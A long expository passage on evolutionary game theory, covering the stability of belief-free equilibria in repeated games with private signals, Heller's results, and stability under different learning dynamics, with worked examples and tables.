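Suppose each player gets a signal of the partner's action after each round. Each signal is correct 90% of the time, and errors in the two players' signals are independent. Both players plan to cooperate until they see a defection and then defect forever. Since both cooperate in the first round, a player who sees a defection in that round knows the signal is wrong. The partner has most likely seen cooperation and will keep cooperating, so the player does better by ignoring the signal. But if both players ignore signals of defection, nothing deters either of them from defecting.

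*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains why the problem is general, building on work by Hitoshi Matsushima. If players do not randomise and their errors are independent, a player's signals carry no information about whether the partner is about to punish or cooperate. The player will therefore act on those signals only if both responses are equally good. So any equilibrium that does more than repeat a one-round equilibrium must leave some player indifferent between actions at some point.

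### Equilibria built on indifference

In a belief-free equilibrium, a player's plan for the rest of the game is always a best reply, whatever the partner has seen, so players never have to work out what their partners believe, which is the hardest part of analysing these games.

An example uses the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0) and a 90% chance of another round. Players start by cooperating. A player who has just cooperated does so again if the other player also cooperated, but defects with a probability of about 17% if the other defected. A player who has just defected cooperates with a probability of about 8.5% if the other cooperated, and always defects again if the other defected.

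These probabilities make the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Over the rest of the game, the partner expects 27.5 if the player is about to cooperate and 11.25 if the player is about to defect, a difference of 16.25. Defecting against a cooperating player immediately gains the partner 2. It also raises the chance of a bad signal from 10% to 90%, which raises the chance that the player starts defecting by 0.8 × 0.171, or 0.137. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.137 × 16.25, which is also 2. Against a defecting player, the immediate gain and the later loss are both 1. So the partner averages 2.75 per round with any strategy.

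Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki devised strategies of this kind. According to *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016), their equilibrium gives the highest average payoff of any belief-free equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the paper's condition for such an equilibrium to exist, the chance that the game continues must be at least 61% with these payoffs and signals.

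Belief-free equilibria mattered because economists used them to prove folk theorems, which show that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ely and Välimäki (1999) proved such a theorem for signals that are accurate but private, and possibly independent. In *Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2005) worked out which payoffs these equilibria can support in general. The set is large, but in most games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma it is too small to give a folk theorem. Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi gave another argument for belief-free equilibria in 2013, showing that, generically, only they remain equilibria when the way signals depend on actions changes slightly.

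### How defectors get in

If every strategy earns 2.75 against the incumbents, always defecting is an alternative best reply. The table gives average payoffs per round in the example.

| | Partner is an incumbent | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent earns** | 2.75 | 0.56 |
| **Defector earns** | 2.75 | 1 |

Incumbents punish mildly, so they still cooperate in about 44% of their rounds with a defector and earn nothing in those rounds. Defectors avoid this loss when they meet each other. If they make up a share ε of the population, their average payoff is 0.44ε higher than the incumbents', so the equilibrium is vulnerable to them. At a 10% share, defectors average 2.58 and incumbents 2.53, both below the 2.75 that incumbents earn when there are no defectors. If the defectors take over, everyone earns 1. Defectors therefore lower the population's payoff as they spread, whereas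 experimenters with a secret handshake in a coordination game raise it.

A group that always cooperates cannot invade in the same way. Its members earn 3 with one another, but incumbents, who occasionally defect by mistake, earn 3.17 against them because the cooperators never respond.

The defectors also meet Swinkels's stricter standard for experimenters. Every strategy earns 2.75 against incumbents and none earns more than 1 against a defector, so always defecting is a best reply to the population at every stage of the invasion. But the defectors' advantage is small at first. Under the replicator equation, they take about 235 time units to grow from 1% to 50% of the population, and a payoff reduction of 0.01 per round would keep any group smaller than 2.3% from growing.

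### Which belief-free equilibria can be stable?

Heller proves that the weakness extends beyond this example. His first result is that a belief-free equilibrium can be an ESS only if it is trivial, meaning that the players play a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game in every round, regardless of what they have seen. He assumes that every signal is possible after every pair of actions, and he counts strategies that always lead to the same behaviour as one strategy.

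The proof uses Ely and colleagues' observation that a player's optimal actions in a given round do not depend on that player's own history. If a plan is a best reply whatever the partner has seen, it is still a best reply when the player adopts it after a different signal. Experimenters can therefore choose any optimal action in each round and still earn as much against incumbents as incumbents earn against each other.

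The experimenters can ignore all signals and play, in each round, a symmetric equilibrium of the one-round game restricted to the optimal actions. An incumbent who meets one of them chooses from the same actions and cannot do better against that equilibrium than another experimenter does. The experimenters therefore earn at least as much as the incumbents, so the convention is not an ESS unless the two strategies are the same. If they are the same, the incumbents' play does not depend on history either, and the equilibrium is trivial.

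Heller's second result, that only trivial belief-free equilibria can be neutrally stable, requires two further assumptions. The first is that the game is generic, meaning that two actions never earn exactly the same payoff against the same action, and that at a mixed equilibrium players do not earn exactly the same on average when their actions match as when they differ. The second is that a player's action and signal together give at least a little information about what the partner did.

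Experimenters can gain by agreeing on one action if the restricted game in some round has an equilibrium in which all players choose that action, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the game is generic, that equilibrium is strict, so experimenters who play it earn strictly more with one another than incumbents earn against them. If no round has such an equilibrium, experimenters can use what they saw in one round to coordinate in a later one.

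In Mailath's bargaining game, tossing a coin between bold and cautious play is an ESS in a single round, but repeating it in every round is not even neutrally stable. Two traders average 2 each if one is bold and the other cautious, but only 1 if they do the same thing, so incumbents who toss a coin in every round average 1.5. Experimenters also toss a coin in the first round, after which each gets a signal of the other's action that is 90% accurate. In the second round, experimenters who were bold and saw a signal of caution are bold again, those who were cautious and saw a signal of boldness are cautious again, and the rest toss a coin. Two experimenters therefore choose different actions in the second round 70% of the time instead of 50%. They average 1.7 in that round, while an incumbent who meets an experimenter still averages 1.5.

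Incumbents who respond to signals are harder to beat, because their responses might happen to suit the experimenters' rule. The proof therefore pairs each rule with its opposite, which here means swapping roles instead of keeping them. The two rules average out to tossing a coin, and incumbents cannot do better than the experimenters against that average. Incumbents therefore do no better than the experimenters against at least one of the two rules, and experimenters who adopt that rule gain from coordinating with one another.

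### Chains of invasion

Heller proposes replacing neutral stability with a milder condition, weak stability. A symmetric equilibrium is weakly stable unless a finite chain of strategies leads from it to an ESS, with each strategy vulnerable to the next. If such a chain exists, a few successive groups of experimenters can move the population to a convention that it will then keep.

The 60:40 mixture in the coordination game fails this test in one step, because it is vulnerable to A, which is an ESS. The equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors passes even when losses exceed gains, because the game has no ESS for a chain to reach. Every neutrally stable strategy passes, because it is not vulnerable to any strategy. Van Veelen's robustness against indirect invasions also concerns chains, but those chains can include neutral steps, while every step in Heller's must bring an advantage.

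In a large family of games, non-trivial belief-free equilibria fail even this test. Heller calls a game recursively strict if it still has a strict symmetric equilibrium whenever the players are all restricted to the same subset of actions. The family includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, symmetric coordination games and many games about contributing to a public good. In a weakly stable belief-free equilibrium of these games, players must play a pure-strategy equilibrium of the one-round game in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only permanent defection.

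In most published belief-free equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma, experimenters who always defect can take over the population directly. If defection is optimal only in some rounds, the takeover happens in two steps. The first experimenters defect in those rounds and cooperate in the others. Once they have taken over, nobody responds to signals, so a second group can gain by defecting in every round. The process ends there because permanent defection is an ESS.

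Other games may need a longer chain of invasions. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two people each claim between 2 and 100 for a lost suitcase. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the person who claimed less gets a bonus of 2 and the other pays a penalty of 2. Suppose the incumbents of a belief-free equilibrium always claim 99 or 100. Experimenters who always claim 99 can replace them, those who claim 98 can replace the 99s, and so on down to 2, after 98 invasions. In the general proof too, each new group plays a best reply to the previous one, and the strict equilibria of the restricted games prevent the sequence from cycling.

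The bargaining game is a Hawk-Dove game, in which each player wants to be bold when the other is cautious, and vice versa. It has no strict symmetric equilibrium, so this theorem does not apply. Heller proves instead that, with informative signals, a belief-free equilibrium of a repeated Hawk-Dove game is weakly stable if and only if the repeated game has no ESS. If there is no ESS, the equilibrium is weakly stable by definition, because no chain can end in an ESS. If there is one, the equilibrium is not weakly stable, which is easiest to see when both actions are optimal in every round. Every strategy is then a best reply to the incumbents, including the ESS, and the ESS does better against itself than the incumbents do against it, so it can invade.

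If both players see the same noisy signal, the repeated game has an ESS. Players can randomise until the signal indicates which of them was probably bold, and then take turns. The belief-free equilibria therefore fail the test. With private signals, Heller leaves open whether there is an ESS, so weak stability might not exclude any equilibria.

In 2002, V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara constructed equilibria that sustain cooperation under private signals without being belief-free. Players randomise at the start between defecting forever and cooperating until the first bad signal. A bad signal is then informative, because the partner may have chosen to defect. But players randomise only if both options are equally good, so defecting forever is again a best reply. Since it is also an ESS, it can invade these equilibria in a single step.

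Some experimental evidence also counts against belief-free equilibria. In the example, the probability of punishing a bad signal falls from 17% to 12% if accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, because a milder punishment is enough when signals are more accurate. But according to Heller, when Matsushima, Tomohisa Tanaka and Tomomi Toyama ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with private signals, people retaliated more severely when the signals were more accurate.

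### Correlated signals and communication

Cooperation can be more secure if the two players tend to see the same signal. A bad signal then suggests that the partner has seen one too and is about to punish, so a player may do strictly better by also punishing. Heller cites work by Mailath, Stephen Morris and others on signals that are almost perfectly correlated. Limited-memory equilibria from games where everyone sees the same signal remain equilibria in this setting, and some of them are cooperative ESSs.

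Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, takes an intermediate approach in which players need to judge only what their partners saw in the latest round. The resulting equilibria can be more efficient than belief-free ones and, with enough correlation, include a strict equilibrium with substantial cooperation. However, Sugaya and Takahashi's result counts against equilibria that depend on beliefs in this way. Heller suggests that the two results together leave defection as the only outcome of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that is robust to small changes in the signals and other people's behaviour.

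In several folk theorems from 1998 onwards, players publicly report the signals they saw, and these reports determine future punishments. Players have a strict incentive to choose the right action but are indifferent about reporting truthfully, because their own reports affect only what others earn. Heller sketches an argument that such equilibria are neutrally stable. Every alternative best reply leads to the same actions and differs only in its reports, so experimenters and incumbents earn the same against any given partner.

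Even when these equilibria are neutrally stable, a population can drift away from them. People who always report good news earn as much as honest reporters, and if they become common, defectors can escape punishment. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023) avoid this in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* by requiring every departure that matters, including a false report, to lower the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount. They prove a folk theorem under this requirement.

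But their theorem requires correlated signals. If errors are independent and actions are predictable, a player's signal does not help predict what the partner will report, so no report can be strictly better after a good signal and strictly worse after a bad one. A player who made up reports with the usual frequencies would go undetected and lose nothing. When signals are independent, communication can therefore make cooperation neutrally stable, but it cannot give players a strict incentive to report honestly.

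If firms with weakly correlated information cannot sustain stable collusion without communicating, evidence that they communicated becomes much more important in competition law.

### Is stable cooperation possible with independent signals?

Heller left this question open in 2017 for players who stay with the same partner and cannot communicate. Later work has found stable cooperation in a related setting, where players meet a new partner each time and know something about that partner's past.

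*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) assumes that each player sees a few of the partner's past actions, drawn at random, and that a small fraction of people follow fixed strategies regardless of their payoffs. A partner who defected often in the past is therefore more likely to defect now.

Cooperation can be stable if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator and people see at least two of their partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and always defect if they see two or more. If defecting gains more against a cooperator, people have the least reason to defect against those with bad records. Defectors then meet more cooperation than others do, so full cooperation is impossible. If strategies can depend only on what people see of the partner, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that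 survives.

With the payoffs used here, defection gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so cooperation fails. Cooperation could be stable if a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 5, which would reduce the gain against a cooperator to 0.5. It could also be stable with the original payoffs if people saw only how their partners had treated cooperators, since punishing a defector would then not appear on anyone's record.

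Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, obtain strict incentives from a count of each person's defections. The count sometimes mistakenly records cooperation as defection. Two people cooperate if both their counts are below a threshold. Let g and l be the gains from defecting against a cooperator and against a defector, each divided by the difference between the payoffs to mutual cooperation and mutual defection. These strategies can form a strict equilibrium only if g < l/(1 + l). When lives are long and errors rare, at most a share l/(1 + l) of the population cooperates. If a lone defector gets 3.5, g is 0.25 and l is 0.5, so the condition holds but at most a third of the population cooperates. Both partners see both records, however, so neither has to guess what the other has seen.

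For two fixed partners with independent signals, later results have mostly narrowed the possibilities. Cavounidis and colleagues consider strategies that remain an equilibrium for every sufficiently high probability of another round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only permanent defection qualifies, because players' indifference between cooperating and defecting depends on the exact probability. If the chance of another round in the belief-free example rises from 90% to 95% with the strategies unchanged, the threat of punishment becomes so strong that each player does strictly better by always cooperating, even after a bad signal. Neither player then has a reason to carry out the punishments.

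They also give a Hawk-Dove game with independent signals that has an equilibrium in which players do more than repeat a one-round equilibrium. Players are cautious in odd rounds. In even rounds, they respond to what they saw, and each is bold half the time on average. A player who is bold in an odd round is more likely to face a bold opponent in the next round, which deters such boldness if the chance of another round is at least 75%. But this equilibrium is not neutrally stable, because experimenters can use what happened in one even round to choose different actions in the next, as in the bargaining game.

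Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, reaches a similar conclusion by adding small, privately known variations to each player's payoffs. A player with even a faint preference for one action will take it whatever the signal was, so non-trivial belief-free equilibria disappear. If signals are noisy and independent, any combination of actions that players are certain to choose in a given round must be an equilibrium of the one-round game. Cooperation is then possible only if some players might defect, so that signals carry information about what kind of partner a player has.

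Barton therefore calls for more work on equilibria in which players act on such beliefs. Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria are of this kind. They can survive small private differences in payoffs, but people who always defect can still invade them. A stable equilibrium would have to keep some uncertainty about whether partners will cooperate, while making permanent defection strictly worse than following the convention. None of these papers constructs such an equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma with independent signals and no communication.

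## Do the results hold with separate roles, continuous strategies and other learning rules?

So far, everyone has chosen from the same finite list of strategies, and better strategies have mostly spread by imitation. But buyers and sellers face different choices, a price can take any value, and people do more than imitate. Evolutionary stability excludes every mixed convention when roles are separate, and it no longer guarantees recovery from a small disturbance when strategies are continuous. Some learning rules also destabilize even strict conventions.

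### Buyers and sellers

If each person is a buyer in half of their meetings and a seller in the other half, a strategy is a pair (x₁, x₂), with one part for each role. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that such a pair can be an ESS only if it is a strict equilibrium. Weibull reports that essentially the same holds when each role has its own population.

If the pair (x₁, x₂) is not strict, then in one role, say the buyer's, some other strategy y₁ does as well against x₂ as x₁ does. Experimenters who play (y₁, x₂) differ from incumbents only as buyers, and buyers meet only sellers, who all play x₂. Both groups therefore get the same payoff, whatever their shares of the population. The pair is then not an ESS, because incumbents in an ESS must do strictly better than a small group of experimenters.

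With separate roles, a mixed strategy can still be neutrally stable. It fails to be only when changes in both roles reinforce each other, as they do in Mailath's bargaining game. If traders in that game cannot tell the roles apart, being bold half the time is an ESS. If they can, experimenters may be bold as buyers and cautious as sellers. Experimenters and incumbents both average 1.5 against incumbents, but against experimenters, other experimenters average 2 and incumbents still average 1.5. The equal mixture is therefore no longer even neutrally stable. The experimenters' rule is a strict convention, much like the rule that whoever holds an object fights for it and the other gives way.

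More generally, suppose that experimenters are bold more often than incumbents by h as buyers and by k as sellers. When paired with another experimenter, an experimenter earns 2hk less than an incumbent would. Experimenters can always make hk negative, and so gain, by being bold more often than incumbents in one role and less often in the other. The same kind of product appeared at the hybrid equilibrium of the Sir Philip Sidney game. A mixed equilibrium of a game with two actions in each role can be neutrally stable only if the coefficient of hk is zero, as it is when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

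This requirement makes sense only if the same people play both roles, because it adds together their payoffs from each. Doubling all the payoffs of one role leaves everyone's incentives unchanged but can make the coefficient nonzero. With a separate population for each role, the equilibrium may then fail the test even though the replicator dynamics still circle it.

In *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics*, Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2013) credit Klaus Ritzberger and Weibull with showing that, for separate populations, strict equilibria are the only asymptotically stable states under the replicator dynamics and related forms of imitation. Other equilibria can at best be Lyapunov stable.

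### A threat that survives because few people test it

In the entry-deterrence game, a potential entrant decides whether to enter a monopolist's market, and the monopolist decides whether to yield or fight. The table gives the entrant's payoff first.

| | Monopolist yields | Monopolist fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant enters** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Entrant stays out** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

Entering and yielding form a strict equilibrium. In other equilibria, entrants stay out because monopolists would fight with a probability of at least one half. Game theorists usually dismiss these equilibria because the threat to fight is not credible. A monopolist who faces an entrant does better by yielding, so yielding weakly dominates fighting.

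Let p be the share of potential entrants who enter and f the share of monopolists who fight. Entering earns 2(1 − f) and staying out earns 1, while fighting earns 2p less than yielding. The two-population replicator equations are therefore

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2f),

df/dt = −2p f(1 − f).

The share of fighters, f, falls whenever anyone enters, but their payoff disadvantage is proportional to p, the share of entrants. If more than half the monopolists fight, entrants lose money, so p falls too and the disadvantage shrinks. The outcome depends on which share falls faster. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that (1 − p)²/[f(1 − f)] stays constant along each path. The threat survives if, at the start, f is above one half and (1 − p)² is greater than 4f(1 − f).

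| Monopolists who fight at first | Entrants who enter at first | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | Nobody enters, 73% would fight |
| 80% | 19% | Nobody enters, 58% would fight |
| 80% | 30% | Everyone enters, nobody fights |
| 90% | 30% | Nobody enters, 76% would fight |

About 11% of starting points lead to deterrence. Weibull concludes that evolutionary dynamics give little support to discarding weakly dominated strategies. He also mentions a suggestion by John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson that this explains some behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Refusing a small offer lowers a player's payoff, as fighting an entrant does, but those who would refuse small offers lose little if few people make them.

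If people take both roles, staying out as an entrant and fighting as a monopolist is neutrally stable whenever the probability of fighting exceeds one half. But once entry stops, the share of monopolists who would fight can drift. If it falls below one half, the next entrants profit and the population moves to entry and yielding.

### When everyone deviates slightly

In pairwise games with finitely many strategies, a convention that resists every small group of experimenters also recovers when everyone's behaviour shifts a little. This link breaks when people choose a number, such as a price or a level of effort. Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel (2005), in *Stability of the Replicator Equation for a Single-Species*, analyse payoffs that, for a single number, take the form

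u(x, z) = −x² + bxz.

Here x is how far a person departs from the customary value, and z is how far the partner departs from it. Departing lowers a person's payoff by x², but if b is positive, departing in the same direction as the partner also adds to it. If everyone else plays 0, a person who plays x gets a payoff of −x², so 0 is a strict convention for every value of b.

When b = 3, if a share ε of the population plays y and the rest play 0, the experimenters earn y²(3ε − 1) and the incumbents earn 0. The experimenters fall behind unless they make up at least a third of the population, however far y is from 0. But if everyone moves to 0.01, the best reply is 0.015, so people gain by moving further from 0. The best reply to 0.015 is 0.0225, and so on.

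The two disturbances differ because a person's loss from departing rises with the square of the distance. A lone person who moves by 1 loses 1, but one who moves by 0.01 loses 0.0001. Even a slight shift by everyone else can outweigh a loss that small. In a finite game, a slight shift by everyone amounts to a complete switch by a few.

Two stricter conditions apply to continuous choices:

- A strict convention is a *continuously stable strategy*, a concept that Ilan Eshel introduced in 1983, if a person gains by moving slightly towards it whenever everyone else plays a nearby strategy z.
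- A convention is a *neighbourhood invader strategy* if it meets the earlier condition of local superiority, earning more against every nearby z than z does.

In the example, a person who moves slightly away from z changes their payoff at the rate (b − 2)z. If b is below 2, moving towards 0 raises their payoff, so 0 is continuously stable. It is a neighbourhood invader only if b is below 1, because it earns 0 against z while z earns (b − 1)z² against itself.

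| Value of b | Best reply when everyone plays z | Strict | Continuously stable | Neighbourhood invader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25z | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.75z | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1.5z | Yes | No | No |

When b = 1.5, the population can return to 0 only in steps. If everyone plays z, a person who goes straight back to 0 earns nothing, while the others earn 0.5z². A person who goes a quarter of the way back earns more than either. Whether the population returns to 0 therefore depends on which strategies people try. If people play only 0 or z, z takes over once more than two thirds of them play it.

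If every value between −d and d is present, values above 0.75d do worse than 0.75d, and values below −0.75d do worse than −0.75d, whatever the partner does within the range. These extreme values die out, and the same argument then applies to the narrower range. After ten rounds, less than 6% of the original range remains. Cressman and colleagues report that, when strategies are single numbers, a convention that is not continuously stable is unstable under the replicator equation. A continuously stable convention attracts nearby populations whose strategies fill an interval around it. To attract nearby populations whose strategies may leave gaps in that interval, the convention must be a neighbourhood invader.

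The speed of recovery depends on how varied the population is. When strategies start out normally distributed with mean m₀ and variance V₀, they stay normal under the replicator equation, and

m(t) = m₀(1 + 2V₀t)^((b − 2)/2), V(t) = V₀/(1 + 2V₀t).

With an initial variance of 0.01, the mean takes 50 time units to get halfway back to 0 if b = 0, and 750 if b = 1.5. If b = 3, the mean doubles in 150 time units. The variance shrinks in all three cases, so people become more alike even when b = 3 and the population abandons the convention.

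Conclusions about stability also depend critically on what it means for a population to be close to a convention, as *Dynamic Stability of the Replicator Equation with Continuous Strategy Space* (Cressman, 2004) notes. A population may be close because few people deviate, or because nobody deviates far.

As of 2005, Cressman and colleagues had proved only that the population keeps coming arbitrarily close to the convention for neighbourhood invaders in general. They could prove that it converges only when both players' payoffs are equal. They also left open whether continuous stability is enough when a strategy has several dimensions, such as price and quality.

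### Best replies and pairwise comparisons

Under imitation, people can only adopt strategies that someone already plays. Under the best-response dynamics, people who revise their behaviour switch to a best reply to the current population, even if nobody plays it yet. Under pairwise comparison, they pick another available strategy at random and switch to it with a probability that rises with the payoff gain.

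The best-response dynamics and pairwise comparison are not payoff-monotone, meaning that a strategy with a higher payoff doesn't always have a higher growth rate. Under the best-response dynamics, every strategy except the best shrinks at the same rate. Under pairwise comparison, people can find a rare strategy as easily as a common one, so a rare strategy may grow faster than a better one that many people already use. Sandholm nevertheless presents local stability results for regular ESSs under both processes, so regular ESSs are locally stable under a much wider range of rules than imitation alone.

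For the best-response dynamics, a short calculation shows why a mixed convention that uses every pure strategy is stable. Let W be the amount by which the best reply to the current population out-earns the average. While one strategy remains the best reply,

dW/dt = u(d, d) − W,

where d lists the differences between the best reply's probabilities and the current shares, and u(d, d) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢdⱼu(i, j). If a neutrally stable strategy uses every pure strategy, u(d, d) is never positive, so W shrinks at least as fast as e to the power of −t. Since W is zero only at an equilibrium, the population approaches equilibrium from any starting point. In rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and losses, it therefore converges to the equal mixture, whereas under the replicator equation it circles forever.

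But neutral stability may offer no protection when some strategies are unused. In the entry-deterrence game, yielding is the only best reply for monopolists as long as anyone enters. If 80% of monopolists would fight at first, that share falls below one half after 0.47 time units under the best-response dynamics, however few entrants there are. Entering then becomes the best reply, and the population moves to entry and yielding. The threat to fight survives under imitation because monopolists respond only weakly to a small difference in payoff, whereas under the best-response dynamics they switch at the same rate whatever the size of the difference.

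Balkenborg and colleagues show the same contrast in a game where the first player chooses T or B and the second chooses L or R. Both get 1 unless they choose B and L, in which case both get 0, so B and L are weakly dominated. If half the first population start with T and a quarter of the second start with R, the replicator dynamics end with everyone in the first population playing T but only half the second playing R. From any starting mix that includes all the strategies, the best-response dynamics lead everyone in the first population to play T and everyone in the second to play R.

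When an equilibrium is not neutrally stable, the population often leaves it under all the processes. With two strategies, every process shifts the population towards the better one, so the 60:40 mixture in the coordination game is unstable under each. Sandholm also compares five standard dynamics in rock-paper-scissors with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. All five lead away from the equal mixture. Under the replicator dynamics, the moves nearly disappear in turn, while the other four dynamics approach cycles in which all three moves remain in use.

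Cycling under pairwise comparison can allow a strictly dominated strategy to survive. Sandholm describes a version of this game with a fourth strategy, a copy of scissors that always earns d less than scissors. While the population cycles, the copy often earns more than rock or paper, so people who happen to consider it keep switching to it. Its share of the population repeatedly reaches at least 10% when d is at most 0.31, and at least 1% when d is at most 0.66.

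### Learning from small samples

The best-response dynamics assume that people know the current shares. If they see only a few others, even a strict convention with a large invasion barrier may be unstable. In the coordination game, A is worth playing only when at least 60% of partners play it. Suppose that people look at two others and choose a best reply to what they see. They then choose A only if both play A. If p is the share of A players, then dp/dt = p² − p, which is negative unless p is 0 or 1. B therefore eventually takes over from any positive initial share, although the usual invasion barrier is 40%.

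With samples of three, two A players are enough to make A the best reply, and the barrier is 50%. The barrier is about 23% with samples of four and approaches 40% as samples grow. Sandholm proves more generally that when people draw samples of k, a strategy takes over from any positive share if it is the only best reply whenever at least 1/k of the population plays it.

People may not know the payoffs, or even that they are playing a game, and have to try each strategy for themselves. *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) studies people who test each of a set of strategies a fixed number of times, each time against a new partner, and then adopt the one with the highest total payoff. Building on work by Rajiv Sethi, the paper shows that strict equilibria can be unstable under such rules.

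Near a strict convention, most tests involve only incumbents, and the convention does best. Occasionally a partner is an experimenter, which can mislead the person testing in two ways. Sandholm and colleagues call the experimenter a *supporter* if the meeting raises another strategy's result above the convention's, and a *spoiler* if it lowers the convention's result below another strategy's. Experimenters test and revise too, and nearly all of them return to the convention. Their share therefore grows if each of them misleads more than one other person, on average, before revising, which resembles the condition for an epidemic to spread.

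In one of their games, the convention is even strictly dominant:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses 1** | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Player chooses 2** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player chooses 3** | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose nearly everyone plays strategy 1 and a small share ε, the experimenters, does not. Someone who tests each strategy twice usually gets a total of 12 from strategy 1 and 8 from strategy 2. But with a probability of about 2ε, they meet an experimenter in one test of strategy 1 and their total from it drops to 7, so strategy 2 looks better. New experimenters appear at a rate of about 2ε and existing ones return to strategy 1 at a rate of about ε, so their share grows. If people test all three strategies and choose at random when totals tie, the population settles with about 29% playing dominated strategies.

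With a single test, the misleading result has a probability of only about ε. This roughly balances the return of experimenters, and the convention is stable, though it recovers extremely slowly. With three tests, one bad meeting still leaves strategy 1 ahead of strategy 2, by 13 to 12, so it misleads nobody. Adding tests can therefore make a convention less stable at first and more stable later.

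The equilibrium of the Traveller's Dilemma, where everyone claims 2, needs many more tests to be stable. At this equilibrium, a person who tests that claim κ times gets 2κ in total. If one of κ tests of claim 100 meets another person who claims 100, that test earns 100 and the rest earn nothing, so claiming 100 looks better if κ is below 50. The results of Sandholm and colleagues imply that the equilibrium is unstable if people test every claim 49 times or fewer and stable if they test every claim at least 51 times. At exactly 50, stability depends on how they break ties.

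The paper also proves that every strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable if people test each option enough times. Evolutionary stability is therefore a good guide when people have tried each option many times, but a poor one when they judge by a few trials.

### Rules that respond to trends

Some learning rules instead stabilise mixed equilibria that populations leave under ordinary learning. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied games in which each of three populations learns without using the others' payoffs, and the only equilibrium is completely mixed. In one such game, the first player wants to differ from the second, the second from the third and the third from the first. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that the equilibrium is unstable except in borderline cases. Near such an equilibrium, a population's current shares do not directly affect their own rate of change, because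 nobody's payoff depends on their own population. The eigenvalues of the linear approximation therefore sum to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

The argument assumes that a population's state consists only of the current share of people using each strategy. A higher-order rule adds memory, such as a running average of past payoffs that lets people estimate a trend. Toonsi and Shamma (2026) prove in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that for any isolated, completely mixed equilibrium that meets a mild regularity condition, some higher-order version of the replicator dynamics makes it locally stable. Players still need to know only their own payoffs, and the equilibrium remains stable if the game changes slightly.

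Rock-paper-scissors with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2 shows how this can work in a single population. Suppose people respond to each move's current payoff plus γ times its rate of change. They then turn towards the next move earlier as the population circles. If they estimate the trend accurately, the population spirals inward instead of outward once γ exceeds 3/14, or about 0.21 time units. The equal mixture is then asymptotically stable, although it is not neutrally stable.

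Anticipation does not stabilize the 60:40 equilibrium of the coordination game. If people estimate the trend by comparing payoffs with a running average that adjusts at rate λ, the linear approximation has determinant −1.2λ, whatever weight they give the trend. Because the determinant is negative, some deviations always grow. The population moves steadily away from the equilibrium instead of circling it, and if it moves slowly enough, payoffs stay so close to their running average that people detect almost no trend to correct for.

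More elaborate rules can stabilise even a mixed equilibrium of this type. Toonsi and Shamma construct rules for two players who each get 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The 50:50 equilibrium becomes stable, but one player's rule has an internal memory that grows without limit when payoffs are constant. If one action always gives 1 and the other always gives 0, this player can end up always choosing the action that gives 0. Toonsi and Shamma prove that such unstable memory is unavoidable in two-action games where both players get the same payoffs and learn in the same way.

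Requiring that people eventually play a best reply to constant payoffs would exclude this rule, but it would still be false that all sensible dynamics lead away from an equilibrium that is not neutrally stable. The trend-following rule in rock-paper-scissors meets the requirement. Toonsi and Shamma also give a three-action coordination game in which an ordinary anticipatory rule stabilises the completely mixed equilibrium, though only for a fairly small range of starting points.

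These rules do not contradict Heller's conclusion about processes in which more successful strategies become more frequent, because a trend-follower may choose an action that currently earns less. A rule must also suit the game to stabilise its equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma describe pairs of four-player games with the same payoff tables but different partners, and prove that no rule in a broad class can stabilise the mixed equilibrium in both. A population would therefore need a reason to learn in the particular way that protects its convention. If the population contains only incumbents and experimenters, and the experimenters earn more in every mix of the two, following the trend does not keep the convention stable, because the experimenters' payoff lead and the trend in that lead both favour switching to their strategy.
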